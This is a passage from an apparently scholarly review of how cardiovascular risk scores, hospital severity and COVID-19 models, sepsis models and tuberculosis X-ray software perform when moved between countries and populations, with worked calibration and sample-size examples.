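The proposal would help clinics treat the men at greatest risk first, but it would not make the others safer. Under the new thresholds, a Russian doctor might not treat a man whose risk would qualify him for treatment in France. That may be reasonable if the health service lacks the money or staff to treat everyone, but it does not reflect any difference in what the drugs can do for him. Hageman and colleagues leave treatment thresholds to national guidelines for similar reasons.

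### Three ethnic groups in Singapore

A regional baseline can match a country's average risk but still be wrong for most of its people. Lim, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Cardiovascular disease risk prediction in multi-ethnic Asian populations*, tested the low-risk Asia-Pacific version of SCORE2 in two Singapore cohorts with large numbers of Chinese, Malay and Indian residents. About 5,400 people in each cohort met the SCORE2 criteria.

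The score was reasonably well calibrated for Indians but predicted far too many events for Chinese participants. Lim and colleagues report the error on a logarithmic scale, and their figures imply that roughly 31% to 57% of the predicted events occurred, depending on sex and cohort. For Malays, the score overestimated risk in people with low predictions and underestimated it in people with high ones, so the worst errors affected those who most needed treatment.

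Indian men had the lowest C-index of any group in both cohorts, at 0.692 and 0.649. The score's average predicted risk for them was about right, but it was not very good at identifying which of them would have a heart attack or stroke.

These results seem to contradict the good match that Hageman and colleagues found in Singapore. Hageman's team used records from a health system, while Lim and colleagues used volunteers, who are often healthier than the general population. That could explain some of the overprediction, but it is less likely to explain why the error was large for Chinese volunteers and small for Indian ones, unless the Chinese volunteers were unusually healthy compared with the others.

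Lim and colleagues also recalibrated the American equations for White people, using event rates for each sex and ethnic group in the first cohort, and tested the recalibrated equations in the second.

| Second cohort | Events predicted | Events observed |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese men | 163 | 125 |
| Chinese women | 75 | 50 |
| Malay men | 239 | 233 |
| Malay women | 112 | 151 |
| Indian men | 202 | 208 |
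| Indian women | 115 | 110 |

Even locally recalibrated equations need testing in other local groups. The recalibrated equations were better than SCORE2 Asia-Pacific overall, but they still predicted about 25% fewer events than occurred among Malay women and 50% more than occurred among Chinese women. Both cohorts came from the same city and enrolled people at about the same time, but people in the second were on average 13 years older and had higher rates of diabetes and high blood pressure.

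Differences within a country can also be geographical. According to *WHO cardiovascular disease risk prediction model performance in 10 regions, China*, the WHO model for East Asia underestimated risk in most of the ten regions studied, and recalibrating it separately for each region greatly improved the predictions. It also improved how well the model ranked people by risk across the whole study. Recalibration normally doesn't change this ranking, but giving each region its own baseline risk can move a person in a high-risk region above someone with worse cholesterol in a low-risk one.

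### South Asians in the Netherlands and in India

Migrants' estimated cardiovascular risk depends heavily on the calculator used. *Cardiovascular Risk Estimation Based on Country-of-Birth- and Country-of-Residence-Specific Scores among Migrants* applied several calculators to the same 13,794 people in Amsterdam. One classed none of them as high-risk, while Framingham classed 13.0% as high-risk. Determining which calculator is right would require a study that records later heart attacks and strokes.

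In *SCORE2 cardiovascular risk prediction models in an ethnic and socioeconomic diverse population*, Kist, Vos and colleagues (2023) tested SCORE2 in The Hague. They linked the records of general practices, hospitals and the national statistics office for 155,000 people without earlier cardiovascular disease or diabetes. The low-risk version, which is meant for the Netherlands, predicted 5,495 events, but 6,966 occurred. In the table, a ratio of 1.5 means that 50% more events occurred than predicted.

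| Group | Men, observed/predicted | Women, observed/predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1.30 | 1.22 |
| Poorest fifth by income | 1.54 | 1.64 |
| Richest fifth by income | 1.17 | 0.94 |
| Dutch origin | 1.21 | 1.15 |
| Surinamese origin | 1.92 | 1.86 |

About three-quarters of Surinamese people in The Hague are of South Asian descent, since many of their ancestors moved from India to Suriname when it was a Dutch colony. Even the score's version for high-risk countries underestimated the number of events among the city's Surinamese residents, with observed-to-predicted ratios of 1.45 for men and 1.21 for women. The score was also less accurate at ranking Surinamese men by risk than Dutch men (0.65 against 0.70), and recalibration would not fix this.

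Gaps in the records may have made the underprediction look worse. Smoking status was missing for half of the people, and the researchers counted them as non-smokers, so the calculator would have underestimated the risk for any smokers among them. About a third of the blood pressure and cholesterol values were also missing, and the researchers estimated them. But these gaps would explain the higher ratio among Surinamese people only if their records were less complete or more of their smokers were counted as non-smokers.

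European guidelines suggest multiplying the estimated cardiovascular risk by 1.3 for people of Indian descent, by 1.7 for those of Pakistani descent and by 0.85 for those of African-Caribbean descent. These multipliers come from Britain. A Surinamese man of Indian descent in The Hague would have his estimate multiplied by 1.3, although his group as a whole had 1.9 times as many cardiovascular events as predicted.

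Besides ethnicity, the score missed socioeconomic differences in risk. Among men of Dutch origin, the ratio was 1.45 in the poorest fifth and 1.09 in the richest. Correcting for ethnicity alone would still underestimate risk among the poorest of these men. Britain's QRISK score includes both ethnicity and neighbourhood deprivation. Kist and colleagues suggest that other European countries could use a higher-risk version of SCORE2 for groups whose risk the usual version underestimates. In The Hague, that would have raised the share of men who qualify for treatment from 10% to 17%, and the share of women from 2% to 5%.

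The Dutch and Singaporean studies suggest a similar risk for South Asian men in rich countries, though their results at first seem less consistent. The Asia-Pacific version, which worked fairly well for Indians in Singapore, gives the 50-year-old smoker a risk of 10% in a low-risk country. The European version gives him 5.9%, and multiplying that by the Surinamese men's ratio of 1.92 gives about 11%.

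Neither study shows which score would suit people in India, whose diet, income and access to treatment differ from those of migrants. The Chennai study of body mass index followed half a million Indian adults, but it recorded only deaths. A test of SCORE2 would also need to record non-fatal heart attacks and strokes.

### A test in 6.4 million people

*Multinational validation of the PREVENT and SCORE2 cardiovascular risk equations* (Neuen, Major and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of the newest scores. The researchers combined 44 cohorts and 18 randomized trials to test PREVENT in 6.4 million people, of whom 293,737 had an event, and SCORE2 in 5.4 million, of whom 258,086 had one.

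The two scores had similar discrimination and calibration overall, and both generally performed well across regions. However, they cover different ages, and PREVENT also predicts heart failure.

Neuen and colleagues conclude that the findings support using either score in diverse settings. There is strong evidence that both scores usefully rank people by risk in many countries, but weaker evidence that a predicted risk of 10% matches an actual risk of 10% in a particular country. The study reports results for North America, Europe, "Asia/other" and multi-region trials, and opposite errors in two countries could cancel out in the average for a group as broad as "Asia/other". Follow-up averaged only 5.1 years, about half the period the scores normally cover.

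### Whether death records are good enough

Recalibration depends on counts of cardiovascular deaths, which tend to be least reliable in countries where the imported baseline risk is most likely to be wrong. Hageman and colleagues acknowledge that the data were often poorer in high-risk and very-high-risk countries. In Europe, the SCORE2 researchers had no suitable data on the number of events per death in very-high-risk countries, so they used the figures from the high-risk region.

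If officials in a very-high-risk region missed 30% of cardiovascular deaths at every age, the estimated event rate would be about 30% too low, and the formula would put the 50-year-old smoker's risk at 10.1% instead of 14.0%. That is a serious error, but the low-risk version would put his risk even lower, at 5.9%. Officials would have to miss about 60% of the deaths before the recalibrated score was as inaccurate. Imperfect death records are therefore a poor reason to use another region's baseline unchanged.

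If doctors often record unexplained deaths in old people as heart disease, the score will overestimate risk for them but not for younger people. Using the wrong number of events per death has much the same effect as miscounting the deaths, and nobody can detect this error without records of nonfatal events.

Checking a calculator's accuracy in a new country is difficult when a study misses events. In Russia, Svinin and colleagues followed 7,251 people for seven years and recorded 234 events, but they lost touch with many participants. They estimated that they had missed about a third of all events by comparing deaths in their study with national death rates. Because volunteers tend to be healthier than other people, they adjusted the comparison using data from a Moscow study of the late 1980s and 1990s that had recorded every death.

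After this correction, SCORE2's predictions for men were close to the estimated risk, with a median difference of 0.7 percentage points, but its predictions for women were 2.6 points too high. Without the correction, SCORE2 would have seemed to overestimate men's risk by more than half. The finding that it works for Russian men therefore depends on two assumptions: that the researchers missed non-fatal events as often as deaths, and that volunteers in the 2010s were as unusually healthy as those in Moscow decades earlier.

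Latin American researchers estimated cardiovascular events from deaths differently. *Derivation, internal validation, and recalibration of a cardiovascular risk score* describes their model, Globorisk-LAC. They divided each country's death rates from heart disease and stroke by the share of patients who die. If a quarter of heart attacks are fatal, for example, 100 deaths imply 400 heart attacks. This gives each country its own baseline and avoids sudden jumps between groups of countries. But the death rates were from 2010, and the shares of patients who die were regional estimates, so the result would be wrong for a country with unusually good or bad hospitals.

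A Latin American version of SCORE2 is also in development. According to the European Society of Cardiology's *Improving cardiovascular risk prediction in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2026), the preliminary model used death rates and average risk factor levels from 32 countries, and data on events in 2.6 million people. The researchers planned to add data on 37 million people from Brazil and test the model in at least eight countries, with the final version due at a congress in August 2026. Brazil would then account for more than 90% of the people used to estimate events per death, so testing the model in other countries will be especially important.

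There is much less evidence from sub-Saharan Africa. *Estimating Trends in Cardiovascular Disease Risk* describes how researchers used the WHO score to estimate trends in risk in South Africa, but this does not test whether the score is accurate there. The score's weights came from 85 cohorts, mostly in high-income countries, and its African baselines are estimates. Neuen and colleagues also had no separate regional group for Africa. A doctor in Malawi or Kenya can reasonably use the WHO chart to decide which patients to treat first, but has little evidence that a stated risk of 10% is accurate.

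### How many events a local test needs

The precision of a local test depends mainly on the number of heart attacks, strokes and deaths, not on the number of people. Kist and colleagues required at least 200 events in a group before testing the score in it. A simple formula shows why. If $O$ events occur and the score predicted $E$, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the ratio is

$$\frac{O}{E}\times \exp\!\left(\pm\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{O}}\right)$$

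The table assumes that the score is exactly right and that 5% of people have an event within ten years.

| Events | People followed for ten years | 95% confidence interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 0.76–1.32 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 0.82–1.22 |
| 200 | 4,000 | 0.87–1.15 |
| 400 | 8,000 | 0.91–1.10 |

A local study with 50 events could easily miss an error of 25%, while one with 200 would probably detect it. Even 200 events would be too few to show whether the score works equally well for men and women, or in each ethnic group. Testing six groups, as in Singapore, with 200 events in each would take 1,200 events and about 24,000 people. Most of the Singapore groups had far fewer than 200 events, although the errors for Chinese participants were large enough to be detected anyway.

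For Surinamese men in The Hague, who had 300 events, the formula gives an interval of about 1.7 to 2.15 around their ratio of 1.92. The published interval, 1.89 to 1.95, is too narrow for 300 events. Kist and colleagues also divided these men into five income groups, which averaged about 60 events each, so the ratio of 2.53 for the poorest group is only a rough estimate.

A health service with linked records can run such a test on past patients, as in The Hague, without waiting ten years. Where those records don't exist, researchers must recruit and follow several thousand people. The Russian study had enough participants to record more than 200 events in seven years, but the researchers lost touch with so many of them that the main result depends on a correction.

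## Hospital prediction models and differing patterns of disease

Cardiovascular scores estimate risk over ten years, but hospital doctors often need to know who may die within days or who has a dangerous infection. They can use severity scores and trained models that combine measurements such as pulse, breathing rate and blood test results. The meaning of these measurements depends partly on which diseases patients have, and many hospital patients have comorbidities, which are diseases that accompany the main one.

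Spencer, Yongolo and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,407 adults within a day of their arrival at four hospitals for *The burden of multimorbidity-associated acute hospital admissions in Malawi and Tanzania*. In the three hospitals that take patients directly from the community, 47% had at least two long-term diseases. *One‐year follow‐up of survival and health‐related quality of life* (Yongolo, Simiyu and colleagues, 2025) reports that 44% of the patients had high blood pressure, 31% had HIV and 27% had diabetes. The average age was 45 at one Malawian hospital and 47 at the other.

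People with sepsis, in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs, can be younger still. *The Universal Vital Assessment (UVA) score at 6 hours post-resuscitation predicts mortality* describes 197 patients with severe sepsis in Mbarara, Uganda. Their median age was 34, and 59% had HIV.

These patterns can make a severity score inaccurate. Malaria can cause a high fever and a fast pulse in someone who will recover within days. Advanced HIV or tuberculosis can kill someone whose pulse and blood pressure looked fairly normal on arrival. Undernutrition may also affect the score, because thin people tend to have lower blood pressure. At the rate found in the Chennai study of body mass index (BMI), a patient with a BMI of 17 would have a blood pressure about 8 mmHg lower than one with a BMI of 25, without being any sicker.

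Comorbidity scores add points for each long-term disease in a patient's notes, so they miss undiagnosed diseases. When Spencer and colleagues screened their patients, they found that 40% of those with diabetes, 34% of those with chronic kidney disease and 22% of those with high blood pressure had not known about it. Some of the new diagnoses may be wrong, because acute illness can temporarily raise glucose and creatinine. The screening may also have missed some kidney disease, because it used the 2021 CKD-EPI equation, which missed most cases of reduced kidney function in Malawi.

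The points may not suit African patients either. The Charlson index, an American comorbidity score from 1987, gives AIDS six points, the same as cancer that has spread. That weight predates effective HIV treatment and is now too high, which matters more in a hospital where a third of patients have HIV. In Malawi and Tanzania, patients with one long-term disease and those with two or more each had 1.5 times the death rate of patients with none, after adjustment for age, sex, hospital and severity of illness. Both estimates are imprecise, but they give little support for adding more points with each additional disease.

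*Multimorbidity-associated emergency hospital admissions*, a study protocol, states that risk tools from rich countries underestimate how ill patients in sub-Saharan Africa are. It attributes this partly to diabetes and high blood pressure appearing at younger ages there, as diabetes also does in South Asians. Tests of particular tools have had more mixed results.

### Imported severity scores and an African one

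*Predicting mortality in febrile adults* (Lal, Luangraj and colleagues, 2024) compared three severity scores in Laos, Malawi, Mozambique and Zimbabwe. Two, MEWS and qSOFA, were developed with data from European and North American patients. The third, the Universal Vital Assessment (UVA), was developed with data from hospital patients in six countries in sub-Saharan Africa.

The qSOFA score gives one point each for at least 22 breaths a minute, a systolic blood pressure of 100 or less, and reduced consciousness. MEWS scores the same signs in finer steps and adds pulse and temperature. UVA also includes oxygen level and HIV status, but it gives points for breathing rate only at 30 or more breaths a minute and for systolic blood pressure only below 90.

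A fully alert 32-year-old woman with HIV might have a temperature of 38.0°C, a pulse of 105, a breathing rate of 20, a blood pressure of 110 and an oxygen saturation of 91%. She would score 0 on qSOFA, 2 on MEWS and 4 on UVA, which gives her two points for low oxygen and two for HIV. In the study, 3% of patients with a qSOFA score of 0 died, compared with 35% of those with a UVA score of 4 or more.

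The researchers enrolled people aged 15 or over with a fever and recorded who had died by a follow-up visit about a month later. The analysis covered 2,797 people with a median age of 32, of whom 185 died. The table gives each score's AUROC.

| Country | MEWS | qSOFA | UVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laos | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Malawi | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Mozambique | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Zimbabwe | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
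| All four | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.82 |

UVA was clearly better than qSOFA overall, but within individual countries the difference was statistically significant only in Zimbabwe. The overall qSOFA figure of 0.68 is lower than in three of the four countries, because the same score went with different risks in different places. In Laos, 79% of patients had at least one point and 6% died, while in Mozambique 38% had at least one point and 12% died. The median breathing rate was 22 in Laos, which is the qSOFA threshold, and 20 in Mozambique. Some of that difference may come from how carefully staff counted breaths.

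Changing the threshold would not make qSOFA as good as UVA.

| Rule | Deaths flagged (of 185) | Survivors flagged (of 2,612) |
|---|---|---|
| qSOFA of 2 or more | 57 | 178 |
| qSOFA of 1 or more | 136 | 1,225 |
| UVA of 2 or more | 151 | 719 |

HIV explains much of UVA's advantage. Among patients of the same age and sex with the same MEWS or qSOFA score, those with HIV had about five times the odds of dying. When Lal and colleagues added HIV status to the imported scores, the AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.74 for MEWS and from 0.68 to 0.78 for qSOFA. A hospital that already uses qSOFA could therefore get most of UVA's benefit by also asking patients about their HIV status or giving them a rapid test.

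HIV status may add less to prediction elsewhere. In *Performance of the Universal Vital Assessment (UVA) mortality risk score*, a study of 573 patients with infections at a Rwandan hospital, UVA had an AUROC of 0.77 with or without its HIV points. Using UVA's cut-offs in qSOFA raised qSOFA's AUROC from 0.66 to 0.71, so the cut-offs probably help too. All these figures are uncertain because only 40 of the patients died.

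An imported score can also do well. In *Performance Assessment of the Universal Vital Assessment Score*, NEWS, a British early warning score, had an AUROC of 0.81 among patients with fever in northern Tanzania, compared with 0.85 for UVA. UVA's good result in Laos, where under 1% of patients reported having HIV, suggests that an African score can work outside Africa.

The four-country study could not test the points UVA gives for a low temperature, because everyone in it had a fever. It also left out 32% of those enrolled because they were lost to follow-up or a measurement was missing. If everyone lost to follow-up had died, UVA's AUROC would have been only 0.63, though still the highest of the three.

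### COVID-19 models in nine countries

A score with three to seven simple items is easy to use in other countries, but models that need more information often cannot be tested in poorer hospitals. Damen, Arshi and colleagues (2024), in *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission*, looked for COVID-19 models that they could test on hospital records from the World Health Organization's Global Clinical Platform. They used data on 11,338 patients in Burkina Faso, Cameroon, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Guinea, India, Niger, Nigeria, Zambia and Zimbabwe.

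The researchers began with 144 models that predicted death or admission to intensive care. They excluded 35 for a high risk of bias in how the developers had chosen patients or predictors. Of the remaining 109, they dropped 94 because the platform lacked a predictor, such as a blood test or scan, or had it for fewer than a fifth of patients. They dropped another 11 because the complete formula was unpublished and the developers did not supply it. That left four models, one from Britain and three from China.

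| Model | Outcome | Events used to build it | AUROC | Observed/predicted events | Likely range in a new country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British, 4 predictors | Death | 110 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.10–5.70 |
| Chinese, 3 predictors | Death | 19 | 0.76 | 1.32 | 0.35–4.99 |
| Chinese, 12 predictors | Death | 30 | 0.84 | 4.36 | 1.71–11.10 |
| Chinese, 6 predictors | Intensive care | 68 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.20–2.35 |

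The models ranked patients fairly well. The British model had a higher AUROC than in its development data (0.81 against 0.73). The platform's patients were younger (median age 43, against 71) and probably more varied, which makes ranking easier.

Calibration was much worse. The model with 12 predictors ranked patients best, but more than four people died for each death it predicted. Seven of its predictors are other diseases or weakened immunity, and the platform's records show chronic kidney disease in only 1.2% of patients and lung disease in 0.6%. If many cases of these diseases were undiagnosed, the model would have scored those patients as healthier than they were and predicted too few deaths. Patients in the nine countries were also more than twice as likely to die as those in the model's development data, possibly because oxygen was scarce or patients reached hospital late.

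All four models also gave predictions that were too extreme. The calibration slope measures this, and is 1 for a well-calibrated model. It was 0.85 for the British model and 0.37 for the one that predicted intensive care. With a slope of 0.37, two patients whose predicted odds differ by a factor of 10 have actual odds that differ by a factor of only about 2.3 ($10^{0.37}$).

These errors also have causes other than the move to poorer countries. A model built from 19 or 30 deaths will usually make predictions that are too extreme, even at another hospital in the same city. The British model was built from the most events and had the best calibration slope. Intensive care admission is also a poor outcome to compare across countries, because it depends on how many beds a hospital has. Admission data were missing for 52% of patients, so the researchers had to estimate them.

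Recalibration could correct the average error, but the likely ranges are so wide that each country would need its own correction.

Building a model nearer to where it will be used helps only if hospitals can collect its predictors. *Training and testing of a gradient boosted machine learning model* describes a COVID-19 model for emergency departments in South Africa that, like UVA, needs a pulse oximeter, a clip that measures oxygen in the blood. The paper warns that poorer hospitals may be unable to use the model for this reason.

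### A British COVID-19 model in Vietnam

Yang, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizability assessment of AI models across hospitals*, tested how well a model works at a hospital that treats very different patients and lacks some of the blood tests the model uses. The model uses routine measurements to estimate whether a patient has COVID-19, so that staff can isolate likely cases before the laboratory result arrives. In an earlier trial at an Oxford hospital, a version of the model correctly ruled out COVID-19 in 58.5% of the uninfected patients whom doctors had suspected of having it.

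The researchers trained the model on emergency patients in Oxford. The 701 patients with COVID-19 came from the first wave. For each of them, the researchers chose 20 patients of similar age from 114,957 visits before December 2019, when nobody in Oxford could have had the disease. They then tested the model on later patients at Oxford and three other British hospital trusts, and at two infectious disease hospitals in Vietnam.

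| | Britain | Ho Chi Minh City | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients tested | 72,223 | 1,820 | 1,611 |
| Type of patient | Emergency | Intensive care | Intensive care |
| Share with COVID-19 | 4–12% | 74.7% | 65.4% |

The full British model used 25 measurements, but the Vietnamese database had only 14 of them. It lacked C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, and the counts of each type of white cell, including the eosinophils and basophils that had been especially useful in Britain. The researchers therefore trained a new version on the 14 shared measurements. Using fewer measurements lowered the AUROC in Britain from about 0.86–0.89 to 0.76–0.82.

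The loss was much larger in Vietnam. The best of three model types there, a neural network, had an AUROC of 0.577 in Ho Chi Minh City (95% confidence interval 0.551 to 0.604) and 0.515 in Hanoi (0.491 to 0.541), which is no better than chance.

In Ho Chi Minh City, the model's specificity was 14%, so it flagged about 396 of the 460 people without COVID-19. Readers could have missed this failure if they had seen only the model's other results. It detected 91% of the infected patients, and about 76% of the people it flagged had COVID-19. That was barely higher than the 75% of all patients there who had the disease, so a flag added almost no information.

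Yang and colleagues checked whether wrong labels explained the poor result. Some Hanoi patients had been labelled using only a rapid test or a written diagnosis, but when the researchers kept only those with a laboratory PCR test, the AUROC was 0.492, no better than chance. They also found errors in the measurements. The lowest haemoglobin was 11 grams per litre, which is barely compatible with life and may be an ordinary result of 11 grams per decilitre entered in the wrong unit. They kept such values because a hospital using the model would have them too.

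### Filling in tests, local training and transfer learning

The researchers first tried to fill in the 11 missing measurements. For each Vietnamese patient, they found the British patients with the most similar values for the 14 shared measurements and combined those patients' results to estimate the other 11. They then applied the full British model.

The gain was tiny, and in Hanoi it could be due to chance. A blended eosinophil count is based on similar British patients, so it can't replace a measurement of the Vietnamese patient's own blood. Only about 6% of the British patients had COVID-19, so a Vietnamese patient with COVID-19 would usually have received values from people without it.

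The other repairs used local data. At each Vietnamese hospital, the researchers trained on the earliest 20% of patients (about 360 people in Ho Chi Minh City and 320 in Hanoi), used the next 20% to choose a threshold, and tested on the remaining 60%. For transfer learning, they started from the Oxford network instead of a new one.

| Method | Ho Chi Minh City | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| British model unchanged | 0.577 | 0.515 |
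| Missing tests filled in | 0.590 | 0.522 |
| Trained locally | 0.664 | 0.662 |
| Transfer learning | 0.707 | 0.650 |

Transfer learning was significantly better than local training in Ho Chi Minh City but slightly worse in Hanoi. More consistently, data from a few hundred local patients were more useful than data from many thousands of British ones. The unchanged British model scored 0.562 and 0.489 on the same later patients, so the gain from local data was slightly larger than the table shows.

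Adjusting the network with data from one Vietnamese hospital also improved its performance at the other. The network adjusted in Ho Chi Minh City had an AUROC of 0.653 in Hanoi, and the one adjusted in Hanoi had an AUROC of 0.656 in Ho Chi Minh City. A hospital with no data of its own might therefore do better with a model adapted at a similar hospital nearby than with the original.

None of the repaired models was good enough to guide isolation. Adding the filled-in test results to transfer learning raised the best AUROC only to 0.727. In Ho Chi Minh City, specificity after transfer learning was about 40%, so the model still flagged most patients who did not have COVID-19.

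### Why the fall cannot be put down to Vietnam

The patients' country was only one of many things that changed, so these results alone cannot show that a British model fails on Vietnamese people. The Vietnamese patients were in intensive care rather than an emergency department, they were much sicker, and the data ran to the end of 2022, by which time there were new variants of the virus.

The change in the comparison group may matter most. In Britain, the patients without COVID-19 included anyone who came to an emergency department, such as someone with a broken leg, while in Vietnam most had another serious infection. Bacterial pneumonia can cause fever, fast breathing and abnormal blood counts, as COVID-19 can.

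The AUROC compares random pairs of patients, one with COVID-19 and one without, however common each kind is. If a share $s$ of the patients without COVID-19 have another infection, then

$$\text{AUROC} = s \times A_{\text{infection}} + (1-s) \times A_{\text{other}}$$

where the two $A$ values are the AUROCs against each kind of patient. Suppose a model scores 0.90 against patients with injuries and other non-infectious problems, but only 0.55 against those with other infections. In an emergency department where a quarter of the comparison group has an infection, its AUROC is 0.81. In a ward where all of them do, it is 0.55. These invented figures are close to the real ones, yet the model and the country stay the same.

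The high share of patients with COVID-19 therefore does not itself lower the AUROC, but it is a sign of how differently the hospitals selected their patients. Yang and colleagues acknowledge most of these differences. They also point out that the model used measurements taken at hospital admission, when the model could still have helped with triage. By the time a patient reaches intensive care, doctors in Vietnam usually know the diagnosis.

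Their earlier British study cannot settle the question. When Yang and colleagues applied models unchanged across four British hospital trusts, the average AUROCs stayed between 0.86 and 0.92, but all the patients were emergency admissions. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* reports that ten image models also lost little accuracy at a new British trust but did poorly on international data. International datasets can also differ in how ill the patients are and what other conditions they have.

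Two further tests would help distinguish between the explanations. Researchers could test the model on British intensive care patients, comparing those with COVID-19 to those with other infections. If the AUROC fell to about 0.55 there too, the move to Vietnam would not be needed to explain the result. Researchers could also test the model on ordinary emergency patients in Vietnam, the group such a tool is meant for.

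### Training on both countries at once

Yang, Clifton and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating machine learning bias between high income and low–middle income countries*, then trained models on patients from the four British trusts and the Ho Chi Minh City hospital together. The Vietnamese patients were only 2.6% of the 42,385 training patients. This study had 19 shared measurements, including eosinophils and basophils, so any improvement on the first study comes partly from the extra measurements.

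The researchers tried two methods of reducing the gap between hospitals. In adversarial debiasing, a second network predicts which hospital a patient came from, and training penalizes the main network when that prediction is correct. In the reinforcement learning method, the model receives a reward for each correct answer, with the rewards set to discourage differences between hospitals.

| Model | AUROC, all patients | AUROC, Ho Chi Minh City | Specificity, Ho Chi Minh City |
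|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 0.866 | 0.723 | 17% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.852 | 0.757 | 23% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.858 | 0.781 | 24% |
| XGBoost | 0.876 | 0.836 | 16% |

Reinforcement learning improved the ranking of Vietnamese patients but slightly reduced overall performance. XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees, did better in Vietnam without any debiasing. The researchers still rated it the least fair model, because they judged fairness by how much the rates of correct and false alarms varied between hospitals. Those rates depend on the threshold, and the researchers used one threshold for all five sites. XGBoost flagged 84% of the uninfected patients in Ho Chi Minh City, but it ranked patients well enough that a higher local threshold could have removed many of those false alarms.

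Another possible cause of the many false alarms is the high infection rate among the Vietnamese patients. Three-quarters of them had COVID-19, so they made up about 28% of all the infected patients in the training data. A model could improve its overall score by recognizing Vietnamese patients and flagging nearly all of them, much as the hip fracture network relied on the type of scanner.

Breathing rate and temperature differed far more between Britain and Vietnam than between British trusts. Yang and colleagues suggest that busy nurses in Ho Chi Minh City may have counted breaths carefully only when a patient looked unwell, and note that the hospital took temperatures in the armpit with non-digital thermometers. Leaving out temperature raised the neural network's AUROC there from 0.723 to 0.768. Leaving out breathing rate lowered it to 0.694, because breathing rate was the most useful predictor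 of COVID-19 even when staff measured it roughly. Counting breaths more carefully might improve predictions more than another change to the model.

### Sepsis models in intensive care

Recent studies have tested sepsis models across countries in the same type of ward, which removes one of the problems in the Vietnamese comparison. In *Evaluating the generalisability of LiSep LSTM for early prediction of septic shock*, Tan, Froese and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure during sepsis. They trained it on intensive care records from Boston and tested it in Amsterdam, then did the reverse, and also trained it on both sets of records together.

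Each measurement was rescaled using the average and spread at the hospital it came from. This would correct for one hospital's thermometers reading half a degree low, but it would also remove real differences, such as one hospital's patients being sicker on average.

The definition of the outcome can also vary between hospitals. Tan and colleagues counted low blood pressure as septic shock only if the patient had already received enough fluid. Two patients with the same illness could get different labels because their doctors gave them different amounts of fluid. A model trained in one country may therefore partly predict how doctors there treat sepsis.

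A model can score higher abroad than in its own country. *Predictive model for daily risk alerts in sepsis patients in the ICU* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.73 in 417 patients at a hospital in the developers' own country, and 0.84 in American records. The two groups were very different, with 16% of patients dying in the first and 58% in the second. The model's accuracy in the first group was 82%, lower than the 84% it would have reached by predicting that everyone would survive.

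Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Development and external validation of interpretable machine learning models*, built models to predict death from sepsis with liver injury using data from 1,550 American patients, then tested them on 229 patients in Xiaogan, China. About 105 of the Chinese patients died within 28 days. By the formula used for cardiovascular scores, a validation sample with that many deaths could easily be too small to reveal a calibration error of 15%.

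All three studies rely on American intensive care databases, but 85% of sepsis deaths occur in low- and middle-income countries, according to *Explainable machine learning models for mortality prediction in patients with sepsis*. Many hospitals there could not provide the hourly readings and frequent blood tests that a model like the Boston one needs, so a short score such as UVA is more practical for now.

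## Chest X-ray software for tuberculosis in seven countries

Software that screens chest X-rays for tuberculosis needs one image instead of a panel of blood tests, so it is easier to move between countries than most hospital models. WHO's *Target product profiles for tuberculosis screening tests* (2025) estimates that 10.8 million people developed tuberculosis in 2023 and that health services failed to detect 2.6 million of them. Laboratories can confirm the disease by finding the bacterium in sputum (coughed-up mucus), but few programs can afford to test everyone, so X-rays help staff decide whom to test. Because many places with a lot of tuberculosis have few radiologists, WHO has since 2021 recommended software as an alternative to a human reader for people aged 15 and over.

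### From an image to a referral

The software uses a neural network to give each X-ray a score, from 0 to 100 or from 0 to 1 depending on the product. A higher score means that tuberculosis is more likely, but a score of 40 does not mean a 40% chance. The software does not use the patient's age or medical history, as *Early user perspectives on using computer-aided detection software* points out.

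The program using the software chooses a threshold and sends everyone who scores above it for a sputum test.

In 2014 WHO published minimum targets of 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity for a triage test, which selects patients at a clinic for a more expensive test. The 2025 profiles set targets of 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity for a test used alone for screening, or 90% and 60% if a second screening test follows. In the same profiles, WHO advises that people with symptoms go straight to a diagnostic test. Triage by software is therefore mainly useful in clinics that cannot give all of these patients a diagnostic test.

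### Seven products on the same patients

*A multi-country head-to-head accuracy comparison* (Worodria, Castro and colleagues, 2026) tested seven products on X-rays from 3,901 adults in India, Madagascar, the Philippines, South Africa, Tanzania, Uganda and Vietnam. All had come to outpatient clinics after coughing for at least two weeks. About 13% had HIV and 21% had previously had tuberculosis. Laboratories checked everyone's sputum with a genetic test and a bacterial culture.

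At 90% sensitivity, specificity ranged from 30.9% to 73.5%. CAD4TB, a Dutch product, had the highest, and the Indian qXR and South Korean INSIGHT CXR also reached 70%. The table applies these figures to 1,000 patients, assuming 228 have tuberculosis, close to the share in the study.

| | Best product | Minimum target | Worst product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 73.5% | 70% | 30.9% |
| Cases found | 205 | 205 | 205 |
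| Cases missed | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| Tests of people without tuberculosis | 205 | 232 | 533 |
| All sputum tests | 410 | 437 | 738 |

The best product would avoid 590 of the 1,000 sputum tests and the worst only 262, and both would miss 23 cases.

Some of the apparent false alarms may be early tuberculosis that the sputum tests missed. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Chest X-ray Computer-Aided Detection Software* followed 483 South Africans who lived with someone who had drug-resistant tuberculosis. More than 30% of those with a high score but a negative routine sputum test later received a diagnosis, either from better samples or during the following years. The share would probably be lower in people with less exposure.

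### Software and radiologists

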